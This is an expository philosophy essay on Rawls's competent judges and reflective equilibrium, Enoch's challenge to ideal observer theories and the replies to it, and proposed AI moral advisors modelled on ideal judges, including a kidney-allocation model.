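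Rawls says that the habits of sympathy, which he calls "virtues of moral insight", secure the conditions in which we believe moral insight is most likely to be effective, "assuming it exists". They do not define what moral insight is or what it reveals. A similar list of conditions could be drawn up for dowsers, who claim to find underground water with a forked stick. A good dowser would be sober, attentive, well informed about the land, and have no financial stake in where the well goes. But if the stick does not respond to water, these qualities will not help anyone find it. Likewise, Rawls's conditions give moral insight its best chance of working if people have any, but they are no evidence that people have it.

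The standard of coming to know is more useful for ruling out ideologies, which claim a monopoly on the knowledge of truth and justice for one race, class or institutional group. People everywhere can have the traits on Rawls's own list. A party that trusted only workers to judge economic justice might reply that workers know exploitation at first hand. Rawls can accept part of this, since he counts direct experience of an interest in a judge's favour. But then experience, rather than class, is the qualification, so a worker who lacked it would not have the advantage, and an outsider with enough imagination might also be competent.

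The rule against choosing judges by their verdicts also applies to people whose verdicts we dislike. Alican tests it on Athens in the age of Pericles, where thoughtful people accepted and even required class distinctions. Rawls cannot disqualify them for that, so he has to find a condition that they fail. The last test of sympathy looks promising, since a master who imagined a slave's interests as thoroughly his own might have found slavery hard to defend. Alican allows that such arguments may work against particular opponents, but thinks it unreasonable to insist that everyone who rejects Rawls's principles fails some condition.

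### Explication and the four tests

Once Rawls has his considered judgments, he looks for an *explication* of them, a set of principles that would reproduce the same judgments if someone applied it deliberately. Write *J*(*c*) for the considered judgment of competent judges on a case *c*, and *P*(*c*) for the verdict that a competent person reaches by applying the principles *P* to that case intelligently and consistently. The principles explicate the judgments if

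*P*(*c*) = *J*(*c*) for every case *c* in the range.

The judgments state only that, given these facts and these interests, one interest should come before the others. They give no reasons. The principles add the general directive. They must be in ordinary language, since competent judges need no training in logic, and they should be as few as possible. An explication is adequate if someone could have reached the judges' verdicts by using the principles. Unlike Firth's analysis of "right", it does not give the meaning of "just", and it does not explain what caused the judges to decide as they did.

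This makes explication an empirical task, and a set of principles could match the judgments without being justified. Rawls therefore gives four tests of whether a principle is reasonable, the first of which is whether it matches considered judgments. He argues that these judgments are more likely than any others to express people's mature convictions, and that personal quirks tend to cancel out over many judges and cases. We would have little confidence in principles that happened to fit the judgments of people under duress.

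The second test is whether competent judges come to accept the principle freely after criticism and open discussion, and after comparing it with their own judgments. The third is whether the principle can settle existing disputes and new hard cases to the satisfaction of nearly all competent judges. Rawls mentions the long-disputed problem of punishment as one where a principle might pass this third test.

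The fourth test allows principles to correct judgments. People often blame others for characteristics they would have had no matter what they chose. Rawls says that when people consider a rule against such blame, they frequently decide on reflection that the rule is right and their judgment was wrong. A principle passes the test if people tend to side with it in such conflicts. It helps if someone can trace the rejected judgment to a factual mistake or a narrow bias, but Rawls does not require this.

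Rawls expects no principle to pass all four tests easily, and thinks that ethics must proceed "piece by piece". More important for reliability, every test depends on the reactions of competent judges. They supply the judgments that a principle must fit, accept or reject the principle after discussion, and decide which feels mistaken when a principle and a judgment conflict. Some critics thought that this gave moral opinion too much authority. O'Neil replies in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* that Rawls relies only on judgments that competent judges share.

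### The Inquisition and freedom of thought

Rawls proposes seven principles of justice and illustrates two of them with a historical case. One creates a presumption in favour of every claim, so that nobody may refuse to satisfy a claim except on the ground that doing so would interfere with another claim. The other specifies what counts as interference. It must be reasonable to expect, from beliefs that inductive evidence can support, that satisfying the claim will directly and substantially interfere with someone else's. Rawls describes this principle as a generalization of the American "clear and present danger" rule on free speech.

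The Inquisition argued that heretics increased the number of the damned and so harmed other people's most important interest, their salvation. If that were true, the heretic's claim to teach would interfere with other claims as seriously as any claim could. Rawls replies that no evidence of the required kind supports the belief, and that the Inquisition's proceedings were therefore unjust under the second principle.

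He then imagines the reverse case, an institution that forbids everyone to believe anything without good inductive evidence and punishes those who disobey. This too is unjust, because there is a presumption in favour of claims and holding an unproved belief does not necessarily affect anyone else. A scientist who works for years on an untested hypothesis does no injustice, and neither does someone with a religious faith. Rawls concludes that people may believe what they see fit, "but not at the peril of another". Someone who acts in ways that affect others' interests needs evidence beyond reasonable doubt for the beliefs they act on.

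The principles yield a rule that most of Rawls's readers accept, and they explain why the two opposite forms of repression are wrong. But the example does not use the procedure Rawls has just described. He takes as his data an "established result" of discussion among moralists, jurists and others who have thought about the question. Such people have usually argued from principles, and the last condition on considered judgments excludes verdicts reached that way. The case is also easy for him because he has already defined a reasonable judge as someone who uses inductive standards to decide what to believe. Such a judge will naturally favour a principle that gives no weight to fears without inductive evidence.

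### Can ethics be like inductive logic?

Rawls says that his method is analogous to the way people justify the standards of inductive logic. In science and daily life, people judge intuitively that some evidence makes a theory credible and other evidence does not. Someone who studies induction looks for principles that explicate these judgments, then checks whether other investigators accept the principles, whether the principles resolve puzzles about evidence, and whether they hold up against settled habits that conflict with them. Each of Rawls's tests for a moral principle corresponds to one of these checks. If a critic objects that a decision could pass all the tests and still be unjustified, Rawls answers that the critic may be asking for a proof that neither ethics nor induction can have.

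But people have a further reason to trust inductive standards. Astronomers use them to predict eclipses, and whether an eclipse occurs does not depend on what the astronomers find reasonable. Rawls himself appeals to science's record when he writes that its development is evidence that people can tell true from false. He hopes that the discovery of satisfactory moral principles would likewise be evidence that people can tell right from wrong. This would satisfy the proviso that moral insight exists, so it matters what would count as discovering such principles.

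Rawls's third test comes closest to prediction, and he compares it with a scientific theory's ability to foresee unknown facts. Someone who has fitted a principle to past disputes over inheritance can use it to forecast how competent judges will decide the next one, and the forecast may fail. But this tests only whether the principle fits the judges' decisions. Similarly, an observer might learn to predict exactly where dowsers' sticks will dip even if there is no water underneath. Digging can show whether the dowsers are right, but nobody has yet found a comparable way to check judgments about justice.

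Rawls could reply that the success of science does not justify induction from outside either, since anyone who infers from past successes that inductive standards will keep working is already using those standards. This is a good reply to someone who wants a proof from neutral premises. But induction could still have failed by its own standards, if its predictions had kept going wrong. The corresponding failure in ethics would be that nobody finds principles that explicate the judges' verdicts and win their agreement, which Rawls accepts might happen. Even if someone found such principles, we would know only that the judges respond in a stable and orderly way, and they might do so because they had similar emotions or upbringings.

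Logic may be a fairer comparison than astronomy. *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart 2025) summarizes Ben Martin's proposal that logicians should choose between theories by explanatory power and predictive success. A "prediction" here is a result that logicians derive from a theory and check against judgments about inferences, so this test also relies on judgment. But Martin holds that some of these judgments, such as those about certain steps in mathematical proofs, are not open to revision. Rawls claims nothing so strong for ethics. He later cited Lincoln's remark that if slavery is not wrong, nothing is wrong, as an example of a judgment that people never expect to withdraw, which is weaker than saying that they could not be mistaken.

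When a moral judgment depends on a factual belief, as the inquisitors' did, ordinary evidence from outside ethics can show that the belief is false. But it cannot establish how much weight a person's freedom to teach would deserve if the belief were true.

### From competent judges to reflective equilibrium

Two decades later Rawls reworked the method in *A Theory of Justice*, published in 1971 and later revised. Rawls (1999) still follows "the general point of view" of the *Outline*. He keeps considered judgments, and sets aside those that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. Considered judgments come from people with the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. He still holds that similar conditions pick out considered judgments of any kind, not only moral ones. He also still looks for principles that match these judgments, and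 now compares this search to the work of a linguist. Native speakers can tell which sentences are grammatical without being able to state the rules, and a linguist looks for rules that draw the same distinctions.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt find no explicit mention of a separate class of competent judges in Rawls's work from 1971 on. The account of considered judgments in *A Theory of Justice* also omits the ban on hypothetical cases and the requirement that other judges agree. Rawls does not even ask whether one person's principles are the same as another's, and says that for his purposes "the views of the reader and the author are the only ones that count".

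Rawls also dropped the requirement that judgments be intuitive. By 1974, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he was writing that people have considered judgments at every level of generality, from particular situations to first principles. In 1951 he had kept judgments separate from principles so that one could test the other. Now a principle could also be a considered judgment, and he relied on adjusting judgments and principles to fit each other. Someone who is sure that the daughter deserves more, but also finds equal inheritance an attractive principle, may give up either conviction or amend the principle to count years of care. *Reflective equilibrium* is the state a person reaches when their judgments and principles cohere after such adjustments.

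Reflective equilibrium extends the fourth test of 1951, in which a principle could overrule some considered judgments, and the wide version extends it further than the narrow one. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person considers only principles that roughly fit her existing judgments, and smooths out the irregularities. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, she considers every plausible set of principles and all the relevant philosophical arguments, and may change her mind radically. Rawls thinks that moral philosophy needs the wide version, though he doubts that anyone can fully reach it. In a passage of the 1971 edition that he cut from the revision, he contrasted moral philosophy with physics. People who see the principles behind their moral judgments can change those judgments, whereas an astronomer with an accurate but unappealing account of the planets cannot change the planets' motions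 to suit a more attractive theory.

Rawls also moves away from the language of tracking. The book's theory of justice uses an *original position*, an imagined situation in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. Rawls writes that, on such a theory, the principles they would choose determine the moral facts. Considered judgments still help to show whether he has described the choice properly, but he no longer presents them as the product of a moral insight that might exist independently of any such agreement.

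Rawls's later conditions on judgment therefore do less than those of 1951, which were meant to find the judgments "most likely to be correct". Rechnitzer and Schmidt call the later conditions a weak filter, which removes obvious sources of error without giving a positive reason to believe what is left, and they would abolish even this filter. A daughter's sense that her brother has wronged her is partial, for example, but it may contain something that an impartial outsider would miss, and she can discount the bias later, when she compares the judgment with everything else she believes. Folke Tersman, whose argument Brun and colleagues also summarize, would make the filter stricter. He holds that a judgment is not a considered one if the person's peers dispute it, which restores something close to the stability condition of 1951. As he acknowledges, this leaves fewer judgments with which to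 choose between rival sets of principles, so several sets are more likely to fit equally well.

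## Whether ideal conditions make sense only as truth detectors

Rechnitzer and Schmidt would admit biased judgments and correct for the bias later. Most people would rather remove the bias first, because biased people get things wrong. David Enoch argues in *Why idealize?* (2005) that only someone who holds the tracking reading can give this reason, because the judge has something to get wrong only on that reading. If he is right, Firth cannot use the most natural defence of his list, since on his theory the observer's reactions are what make moral statements true.

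### The watch

Suppose you use a watch to tell the time. You charge the battery and have the mechanism cleaned to keep the watch reliable. Now suppose that the time were simply whatever your watch showed. Your watch could not run slow, because any reading would be right by definition. You might still charge the battery for some other reason, but not to get the time right.

Enoch applies this to every theory on which the responses of an idealized person make something right, good or reasonable. His argument has four steps:

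1. Improving an instrument in order to get the right answer makes sense only if the right answer does not depend on the instrument.
2. On the constitutive reading, the ideal judge's response is what makes an answer right.
3. So a constitutive theorist cannot defend the judge's traits by saying that they help the judge get the right answer.
4. The theorist therefore needs another reason for requiring those traits, and the other reasons on offer are inadequate, except for a theorist who is willing to revise ordinary moral thought.

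The fourth step depends on going through the alternatives one by one.

### Results, practice and revision

A theorist might idealize because it gives better verdicts. If an act were right whenever somebody actually approved of it, a bully's approval would make bullying right. A theory that consults informed and impartial judges avoids this. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that such a theory could get every case right, but he replies that one could construct many theories that fit the same verdicts, so fitting them is not enough reason to believe any one theory.

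Enoch also suspects that these philosophers are patching a failed theory. Bernard Williams held that a person's reasons must be able to explain what she does, and Peter Railton that what is good for someone must have some appeal for her. Enoch thinks these ideas support relying on people's actual responses, and that their supporters turned to ideal responses only when the actual ones gave implausible answers. He makes an exception for theorists whose original concern was neutral between actual and ideal responses, since better results would then be reason enough to idealize.

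Firth seems to qualify for this exception. He wanted an analysis on which the daughter and the son contradict each other about the house. Their actual reactions differ, so he needed one standard judge for both. But this explains only why there is a standard judge. An analysis based on how any half-asleep person would react would contain no egocentric terms either. To explain why the observer is informed and impartial, Firth appeals to the procedures people already treat as rational.

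Enoch considers a similar appeal to practice from David Lewis. When people are unsure whether something is worth wanting, they try to imagine it fully, and they trust their reaction more once they have. A theory of ideal responses may only extend this practice. Enoch accepts that people do this but thinks they do it because they believe, perhaps without saying so, that full imagination helps them detect values that are already there.

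He illustrates this with an invented theory of religious duty. An "Ideal Prophet" theorist, who does not believe in God, proposes that an act is religiously required if and only if a prophet in ideal conditions would sense it as required. Suppose the conditions are solitude and fasting, and the theorist defends them by noting that believers trust prophets who have been alone and fasted. But believers trust these prophets because they think solitude and fasting help a person hear God. Since the theorist rejects that belief, the theorist cannot use their trust to justify the conditions.

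The example fits Firth closely. He infers that an ideal observer is dispassionate from people's habit of calming down before they judge. If people calm down because they think anger keeps them from seeing the moral facts, their habit is evidence that an ideal observer is dispassionate, but not for Firth's claim that the observer's reactions make moral statements true.

Jurjako (2024), in *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, answers with the case of humour. Few people think a joke is funny independently of anyone's amusement, yet people often correct their amusement. In an example he takes from the philosopher Crispin Wright, a politician's quip seems funny until you learn that you misheard the heckler's question and that the quip depended on an ambiguity that wasn't there. So people can prefer better-informed responses without believing that those responses track an independent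 fact. Enoch could reply that morality is different, since people argue about slavery as though somebody must be mistaken but seldom argue about jokes that way. He would then need evidence about moral practice in particular, and could not rely on the general habit of seeking better conditions.

Jurjako also cites surveys in which many people who class assisted suicide or stem cell research as moral issues treat disagreement about them as a matter of personal opinion. In *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, Sun (2026) doubts that we can learn much from such answers, because someone who says that both sides can be correct may only mean that the same act can be permissible in one situation and wrong in another. Jurjako (2026) replies in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* that even neutral results help him, because Enoch is the one claiming that ordinary moral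 thought presupposes independent facts. Enoch had already discounted what people say about these questions in favour of the standards implicit in how they argue. The example of the quip is better evidence than the surveys because it concerns how people correct themselves rather than what they say about the nature of value.

The last alternative is to revise ordinary moral thought. A philosopher might agree that it assumes independent facts, deny that there are any, and propose a replacement that keeps most of the practice, including the preference for informed and impartial judges. Enoch concedes that his argument does not damage this proposal. This is a large concession, because Lewis, Williams, Railton and the later Brandt all offered their theories in roughly this spirit.

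Revising the concept has its own difficulties, however. Sun suggests that people have a concept of moral reasons because they want to say that some things matter regardless of what anyone cares about. If nothing matters in that way, it is unclear why they should keep a revised concept instead of giving it up. Jurjako answers that morality is useful to social creatures, and he suspects that it would survive the discovery. Firth cannot defend a revised concept, because he claims to say what people already mean by "right". Enoch exempts only theorists who give up that claim.

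### Seeing the option as it is

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, offers a reason for idealizing that Enoch had not considered. Sobel defends theories of well-being on which something is good for a person because she would want it if she were fully informed. He imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. In a sense, she wants a happier marriage that exists only in her imagination, not this one. On Sobel's view, better information ensures that her desire is for the marriage she would actually get, rather than helping her detect a value that the marriage already had.

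He compares this to finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have her cleanse her palate between samples, keep her equally hungry throughout, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste does not always spoil the same flavour. The test could be double-blind so that nobody could steer the result. These precautions make sense even if no flavour is her favourite independently of how she responds to it. They give her accurate access to an independent fact, namely what each flavour tastes like to her, and her liking then determines which one is her favourite.

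Sobel therefore agrees with Enoch that improving the conditions presupposes something to get right, but he thinks this can be what the option is like rather than its value. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already described good desires as those of someone with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what she would be getting.

Sobel also denies that a theorist of this kind ought to start from actual desires. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange for them to refuse the advice because the desires it produced would be alien. He also doesn't think that defenders of full information rigged their theories to get the answers they wanted, since someone trying to do that would be unlikely to pick a judge whose preferences are so hard to know. The same defense applies to Firth, because it is also hard to know what an omniscient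 being would conclude about broken promises.

Enoch rejects Sobel's argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again pointing out that philosophers who want responses to constitute normative facts rarely let all actual responses do so, but privilege some of them. One can press this complaint against Sobel by asking why accuracy should give a desire any special authority, since a desire that rests on a mistake is still a desire. Sobel answers that if wanting something makes it good for me, then I have to want that thing itself, so accuracy is already part of the original idea.

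Sobel's reason clearly supports correcting important errors, but it is less clear that it supports complete information. In an example of Williams's, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to drink a glass of petrol, and it would be perverse to say that he wants what is in the glass. But a climber who does not know exactly how cold her fingers will get still wants to climb that mountain, and not some warmer one. Complete information may also be impossible. Sobel had argued in earlier work that nobody could accurately forecast all her possible first kisses, because after a few she would no longer be in the position of someone who had never been kissed. Firth's omnipercipient observer faces the same problem.

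### Colours in daylight

Jurjako's best-developed reply is an analogy with colour. A red car does not look red in a car park lit by sodium lamps, and someone who cares about its colour will wait for daylight. Yet there are scientific grounds for thinking that colours depend on perceivers. Different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly alike to a normal observer, and the hues form a circle while wavelengths lie along a line, so colours do not correspond neatly to physical properties of light. Jurjako therefore takes seriously the view that

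*x* has colour *C* if and only if *x* tends to produce experience *E* in people with normal vision under normal viewing conditions.

Like Firth's formula, this one is constitutive, but waiting for daylight is still a good way to find out the car's colour. How the car would look in daylight depends on perceivers in general, but not on how it looks to you now. According to Jurjako, Enoch has confused two kinds of independence. A fact can be independent of the procedure someone uses to discover it without being independent of all human responses. Someone who thought colours were intrinsic to objects could learn the science, change her mind, and go on checking colours in daylight as before.

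The same holds for real moral judges. On Firth's theory, how an ideal observer would react to a division of the house does not depend on how the daughter feels this afternoon. She may reasonably try to calm down and learn more to get a better idea of that reaction. A constitutive theorist can therefore give the natural reason for improving *real* judges. This is hard to see in Enoch's example because it contains only one watch.

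The theorist must still explain why the definition of the ideal observer includes these traits and not others. Jurjako answers that thought about reasons, like thought about colour, allows for error, so any theory of it must distinguish how things seem from how they are. But almost any conditions would provide that distinction. For example, if an act were right whenever people would approve of it before breakfast, people could be mistaken about it at other times of day.

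There is a reason to treat daylight as the standard condition for seeing colour. Jurjako suggests that colour vision evolved because it helps animals recognize food, mates and members of their own species, which it does most reliably by day. To explain moral responses in a similar way, we would have to know what they are for. If their purpose is to let people with conflicting interests reach a common view, impartial conditions suit them well. Hume had something like this in mind when he said that people could not converse about character without a common point of view. If moral responses evolved to hold families and allies together, partial conditions might suit them better. The colour analogy shows that a constitutive theory can have well-motivated conditions, but not that impartiality is one of them. Jurjako did not intend it to show this, since the ideal agent in his own theory of reasons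 must be rational but need not be impartial.

### Does the reply cover impartiality?

Sobel restricts his argument to well-being, where impartiality is not needed. What is good for the daughter may well depend on what she would want for herself. He says that his argument extends to reasons for action, and that one successful defence is enough to refute Enoch's claim that all such theories fail for the same reason. That is correct, but defending one theory does not give the others their own reason to appeal to ideal conditions.

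Sobel's reason supports Firth's requirements of omniscience and, with the reservation about first kisses, omnipercipience, but it does not obviously support disinterestedness. Suppose the daughter knows everything about the house, including what it would be like for her brother to lose it, and still wants the larger share because it would be hers. She wants that division as it really is, so her desire does not rest on a false picture of it.

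In real life, having a stake often distorts what people believe. The daughter may count her own sacrifices carefully and forget her brother's, so removing her stake would improve her information. This benefit supports Rawls's requirement that the judge should not stand to gain, because his judge has to find out the facts and can miss some. It doesn't support Firth's requirement, because his observer already knows every fact and disinterestedness cannot add to that knowledge. Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, complains that critics and defenders alike overlook how different the roles of idealization can be. Firth's list seems to combine two of these roles, since some traits inform the observer and others change what he cares about.

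Sobel's reason might also extend to disinterestedness. A comedian's mother shouldn't judge his comedy contest, even though being funny is a matter of people's responses. She may hear every word correctly, but she laughs partly because he is her son. Similarly, the daughter's approval may be a response to getting the larger share rather than to the division itself. If a moral judgment is supposed to be a response to the division itself, then disinterestedness, like the information in Sobel's account, keeps the response directed at the right object.

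This is probably the best case for impartiality that a constitutive theorist can make without appealing to independent moral facts. Its weak point is that the daughter can reply that her getting the larger share is one of the features of that division. To rule out her reply, the theorist has to say that a moral judgment concerns what the division does to a carer and to a parent of three, whoever they are, and not what it does to her in particular. A comedy contest has rules about what the judges should respond to, but for moral judgment the corresponding rule is the requirement of impartiality itself.

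### Defining the moral point of view

The moderate version of the ideal observer theory adopts that rule as a definition. According to *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, the observer's traits in this version define the moral point of view, and they might be necessary and sufficient for moral inquiry without defining what it is for an act to be right.

The moderate theorist can easily answer Enoch. A defendant gets a fair trial only if the jurors have no stake in the outcome and hear both sides. These rules help to define a fair trial but not guilt, so a fair trial can convict an innocent person. Similarly, on this view, someone who asks why a moral judge should be impartial has not understood what kind of judgment she is being asked for. The moderate theorist can also accept a familiar objection to Firth, that it makes sense to say that an ideal observer has got something wrong. This is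 a serious problem for Firth because he defines rightness in terms of an ideal observer, which the moderate theorist does not do.

But the definition only tells us which judgments count as moral, not why we should trust them. We care about fair trials largely because we think they convict fewer innocent people than unfair ones, and new evidence sometimes shows that a particular court was mistaken. The natural reason to trust judgments made from the moral point of view is that impartial inquiry is more likely to reach the truth about what is right, but a moderate theorist who gives this reason has accepted the tracking reading.

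It would be odd for the son to keep condemning a division that he believes he would approve of if he were unbiased. Enoch can explain this oddity by saying that people take these conditions to be reliable. It would be similarly strange to insist that it is noon while believing that a properly charged watch would show one o'clock. The oddity does not help settle the dispute, because it shows only that people give authority to the conditions, which all sides accept.

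### What Rawls can say

Rawls openly gives the natural reason for choosing the traits of competent judges, which is that they serve "coming to know". But he does not say what the judges come to know. He also leaves open whether their judgments come from intuition or emotion, and whether he can use this reason depends on the answer.

If the judges intuit properties that exist independently of them, Rawls's reasons make sense as they stand. If the judgments only express attitudes, there may be no independent fact about justice to discover, and he needs other reasons. Sobel's reasons would then justify much of Rawls's list of conditions. Intelligence, knowledge of the case, a fair hearing for both sides and sympathetic imagination all help the judge understand the conflicting interests more accurately, whatever she goes on to feel about them. The ban on personal gain would still help indirectly,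 by protecting against careless or selective attention to the facts.

The remaining case is a judge who has all the facts straight but wants to keep her cheap flat. Rawls could exclude her by appealing to the purpose of his procedure, which is to decide between competing interests. A brother who loses his share of a house has little reason to accept the decision of someone whose rent depended on it. This is a good practical reason to exclude her, and it requires no independent truth about fairness. But it is a reason to think that the losing side can accept the judgment, whereas Rawls had said that considered judgments are the ones most likely to be correct. He can leave the nature of moral judgment open only if he also leaves open whether his conditions make judgments acceptable to the losing side or more likely to be correct.

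Firth faces a harder choice. If he says that people's procedures are rational because they help to detect what is right, he gives up the constitutive reading. If he says only that people use these procedures, their reason for using them may be incompatible with his theory. He might answer that ordinary people have no settled view about what makes moral statements true, and that their practice fits his analysis as well as any other. Jurjako's reply to Enoch gives this answer some support, but it would make Firth's analysis only one permissible interpretation of moral language, whereas he offered it as an account of what everybody means.

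### Explaining the conditions and testing them

If Enoch is right that only tracking gives a good reason for the conditions, we could understand why people want judges to be impartial and informed, provided that such judges detect moral facts. This would not show that they do detect them. Enoch acknowledges as much when he says that the belief in independent values he attributes to ordinary people explains their practice, "false though it may be".

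People have compared watches with other clocks and with the sun, and have seen what happens when a battery runs down, so we know when watches are reliable and why. Moral judgments can't be checked this way, so the evidence that judgments made under ideal conditions track moral facts has to be more indirect.

There is some evidence that knowledge makes moral judges more reliable, because people can check the factual beliefs behind a verdict. There is also some evidence that having a stake makes judges less reliable, and we can see this without knowing who is right. If the daughter and the son each claim to deserve more than half of the house, at least one of them is mistaken, assuming there is a single correct answer. Over many such disputes, at least half of the claims must be wrong. This is a good reason not to let people judge their own cases. It is a weaker reason to trust people with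 no stake, because they avoid one source of error but may share others. Two neighbours with nothing to gain might agree on an even split because both assume that nursing a parent is a daughter's job.

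## AI moral advisors modelled on ideal judges

In 1956 Jonathan Harrison objected to Firth that nothing fits his description of an ideal observer. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, accept that no human being does, and propose software that would help people come closer. Other philosophers and computer scientists have drawn on Firth or Rawls for quite different systems, some of which would advise one person by her own values, while others predict what a whole population would judge. If Enoch is right about the watch, a designer who copies the traits of a good judge should also be able to say what those traits help the system get right.

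### An advisor that works from the user's values

Giubilini and Savulescu begin with everyday cases in which, they think, people fall short of moral standards they already hold. A woman who cares about the environment wants to recycle her empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where each bin's contents end up. Racist intuitions distort a committed egalitarian's judgments. In the 1990s, outbreaks of bubonic plague in India and Zaire led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which cause more illness and death, did not.

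The user of their advisor starts by entering her moral criteria, which may be values, goals or principles. If she wants to eat out and cares about animals, she might enter "animal welfare" along with a price range. Someone without a moral theory could answer questions about particular cases, and the software would work out rules from the answers. She could also choose a ready-made version programmed by experts in a particular tradition, such as Catholicism or utilitarianism.

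The software then gathers information about nearby restaurants and ranks them by how well they meet her criteria. A strict utilitarian's advisor would consider only expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Other people's advisors would give expected utility whatever weight their users give it. If she and her partner shared the software, it could remind her that her partner buys only fair-trade food. She remains free to ignore the advice.

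The programmers would add "moral filters", which moral experts would help to choose. For example, the software might never recommend killing or stealing. Giubilini and Savulescu justify the filters on political grounds, without appealing to moral truth. They argue that liberal societies already enforce such rules on people who reject them. They accept that the filters would make the advice unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified.

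The advisor keeps only some of the traits of Firth's ideal observer. To avoid circularity, Firth required the observer to know all nonmoral facts. A working program has to limit its search, so Giubilini and Savulescu drop omniscience and omnipercipience and use the user's values to determine which facts are relevant. If she has entered animal welfare as a value, the advisor takes into account farming methods but not the colour of the restaurant's sign. This avoids the circularity only because relevance no longer depends on how an ideal observer would react.

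The advisor is disinterested "unless specifically instructed to do so", so an egoist can instruct it to favour him. It is consistent in that the same criteria and facts always produce the same advice. Giubilini and Savulescu also call it dispassionate, "exactly like Firth's ideal observer", and take this to exclude even love and compassion. Firth's condition is narrower and excludes only emotions directed at particular individuals as such. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that emotions mostly serve as shortcuts for calculation and as signals that something needs attention, and that software could do both jobs better. They admit that software could not supply approval or the motivation to act.

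The user meets Firth's last condition, that the observer be otherwise normal. She is a normal person, so she and the software together are normal in every respect that she has not delegated. Her own values have to settle how much a promise counts against a lost dog, whereas in Firth's theory the observer's normal human responses settle this.

This is why Giubilini and Savulescu give up absolutism. All the advice has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do *x*". They need the user's principles to decide which facts are relevant, and they also want to respect her autonomy. Nevertheless, they think relativism is indefensible and hope their advisor would be a first step away from it, because people who see what their principles imply may revise them. A utilitarian whose advisor tells her to give away half her income might decide to give a third, or might conclude that she is not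 a utilitarian after all. The software would help her towards reflective equilibrium by supplying verdicts she did not expect.

Suppose the daughter and the son each consult such an advisor about their mother's house. She enters the principle that people deserve a reward for care, and he enters the principle that need comes first. Both programs have complete information about the nursing and the roof, neither gets angry, and each gives the same answer every day. Her program recommends a larger share for her, and his recommends a larger share for him. These recommendations do not conflict, since each follows only from one sibling's principles. Firth wanted an absolutist theory so that siblings who disagree like this would be contradicting each other. People look for a good judge because they want to know which of them is right, and the two programs cannot settle that, although they have several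 of a good judge's traits.

The advisor can still be right or wrong about what the user's values imply given the facts. What they imply does not depend on the software, so Enoch could agree that it makes sense to want the software to be well informed, consistent and free of anger. But this gives no reason to want it to be impartial, because an accurate guide to a partial person's values will be partial too. That is presumably why Giubilini and Savulescu let the user switch disinterestedness off. Their conclusion that the advisor "would meet the requirements set by the ideal observer theory" is too strong, because it meets only some of them.

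### Learning a person's values from her past

Users can enter their values only if they know them. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and colleagues (2024) doubt that people always do. They argue that people often form their values by making choices and later infer them from what they did. They therefore propose iSAGE, a language model trained further on one person's records. The person would choose the material, which might include their reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, conversations about dilemmas, and data about their behaviour.

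The advice would be roughly that someone who has made your past choices ranks loyalty above success, and so would probably turn the job down. The model would also give its confidence and the factors behind its answer. Giubilini and colleagues imagine a user, Alex, who cares about her family, phones her parents every week and visits them every holiday. Then she takes a job with long hours and frequent travel. From her calendar and email, iSAGE detects that her visits are getting rarer and suggests video calls. It also reports that over the past year her choices have given career and success more weight relative to family and loyalty.

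Alex still has to decide whether she has changed her mind or has been neglecting her parents, because the missed visits in her records fit both explanations. The records could correct some self-serving memories, since people tend to remember their past choices as better than they were. But they only show what Alex did and thought, so they provide no independent standard for judging her values. Giubilini and colleagues suggest that iSAGE might also consult a model trained on the work of a moral role model such as Peter Singer. This would add an outside view, though again one the user had picked.

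The proposal is theoretical. Giubilini and colleagues cite evidence that language models can infer people's preferences from descriptions of them, but note that nobody had tested this ability in personal moral guidance.

### Correcting judgments about kidneys

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon who was woken by a phone call at three in the morning. A kidney donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others, so Rawls would not have counted his choice as a considered judgment.

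Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want a program that predicts what such a person would decide if he were informed, rational and impartial. They take these three standards from the ideal observer tradition. Their method has six steps:

1. Researchers ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. They clarify vague answers, merge duplicates, and add features that moral theorists have proposed.
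3. They show the edited list to new participants and sort the features into relevant, irrelevant and controversial ones.
4. They ask participants to choose between two patients when some features favour one and some favour the other. Participants may also choose to flip a coin, which helps to identify differences that they consider insignificant.
5. A machine-learning program finds which features influence each participant's choices and how they interact. The researchers test its predictions on new cases.
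6. They correct the resulting model for ignorance, confusion and bias.

In preliminary surveys, the vast majority of participants said that race, gender, religion, political beliefs and wealth should not matter. Almost all said that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should. They disagreed about whether criminal records, mental health and the number of dependants should matter. The fourth step quickly becomes difficult as the list of features grows. If each of *n* features favours one of two patients, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide the features so that each patient is favoured by at least one. That makes 3 conflicts for three features, 255 for nine, and more than half a million for twenty, even without varying the size of the differences. Researchers can therefore ask only about the most informative conflicts.

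To correct for ignorance, the researchers give participants different amounts of information and measure how their choices change. Suppose that 60 per cent pass over a former heavy drinker when they know nothing about relapse, but only 35 per cent do so after reading that such patients seldom relapse. The difference is an estimate of how much ignorance affected the first group's choices, and the program can use it to predict what they would have chosen with the information. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that the participants should see the new information as relevant.

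Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg look for confusion by varying how many features participants have to consider at once. If someone gives great weight to a feature when the patients differ in nine ways but not when they differ in three, the longer description may have confused her. It may also have given her a good reason to treat the feature differently, and they concede that these two explanations are hard to tell apart.

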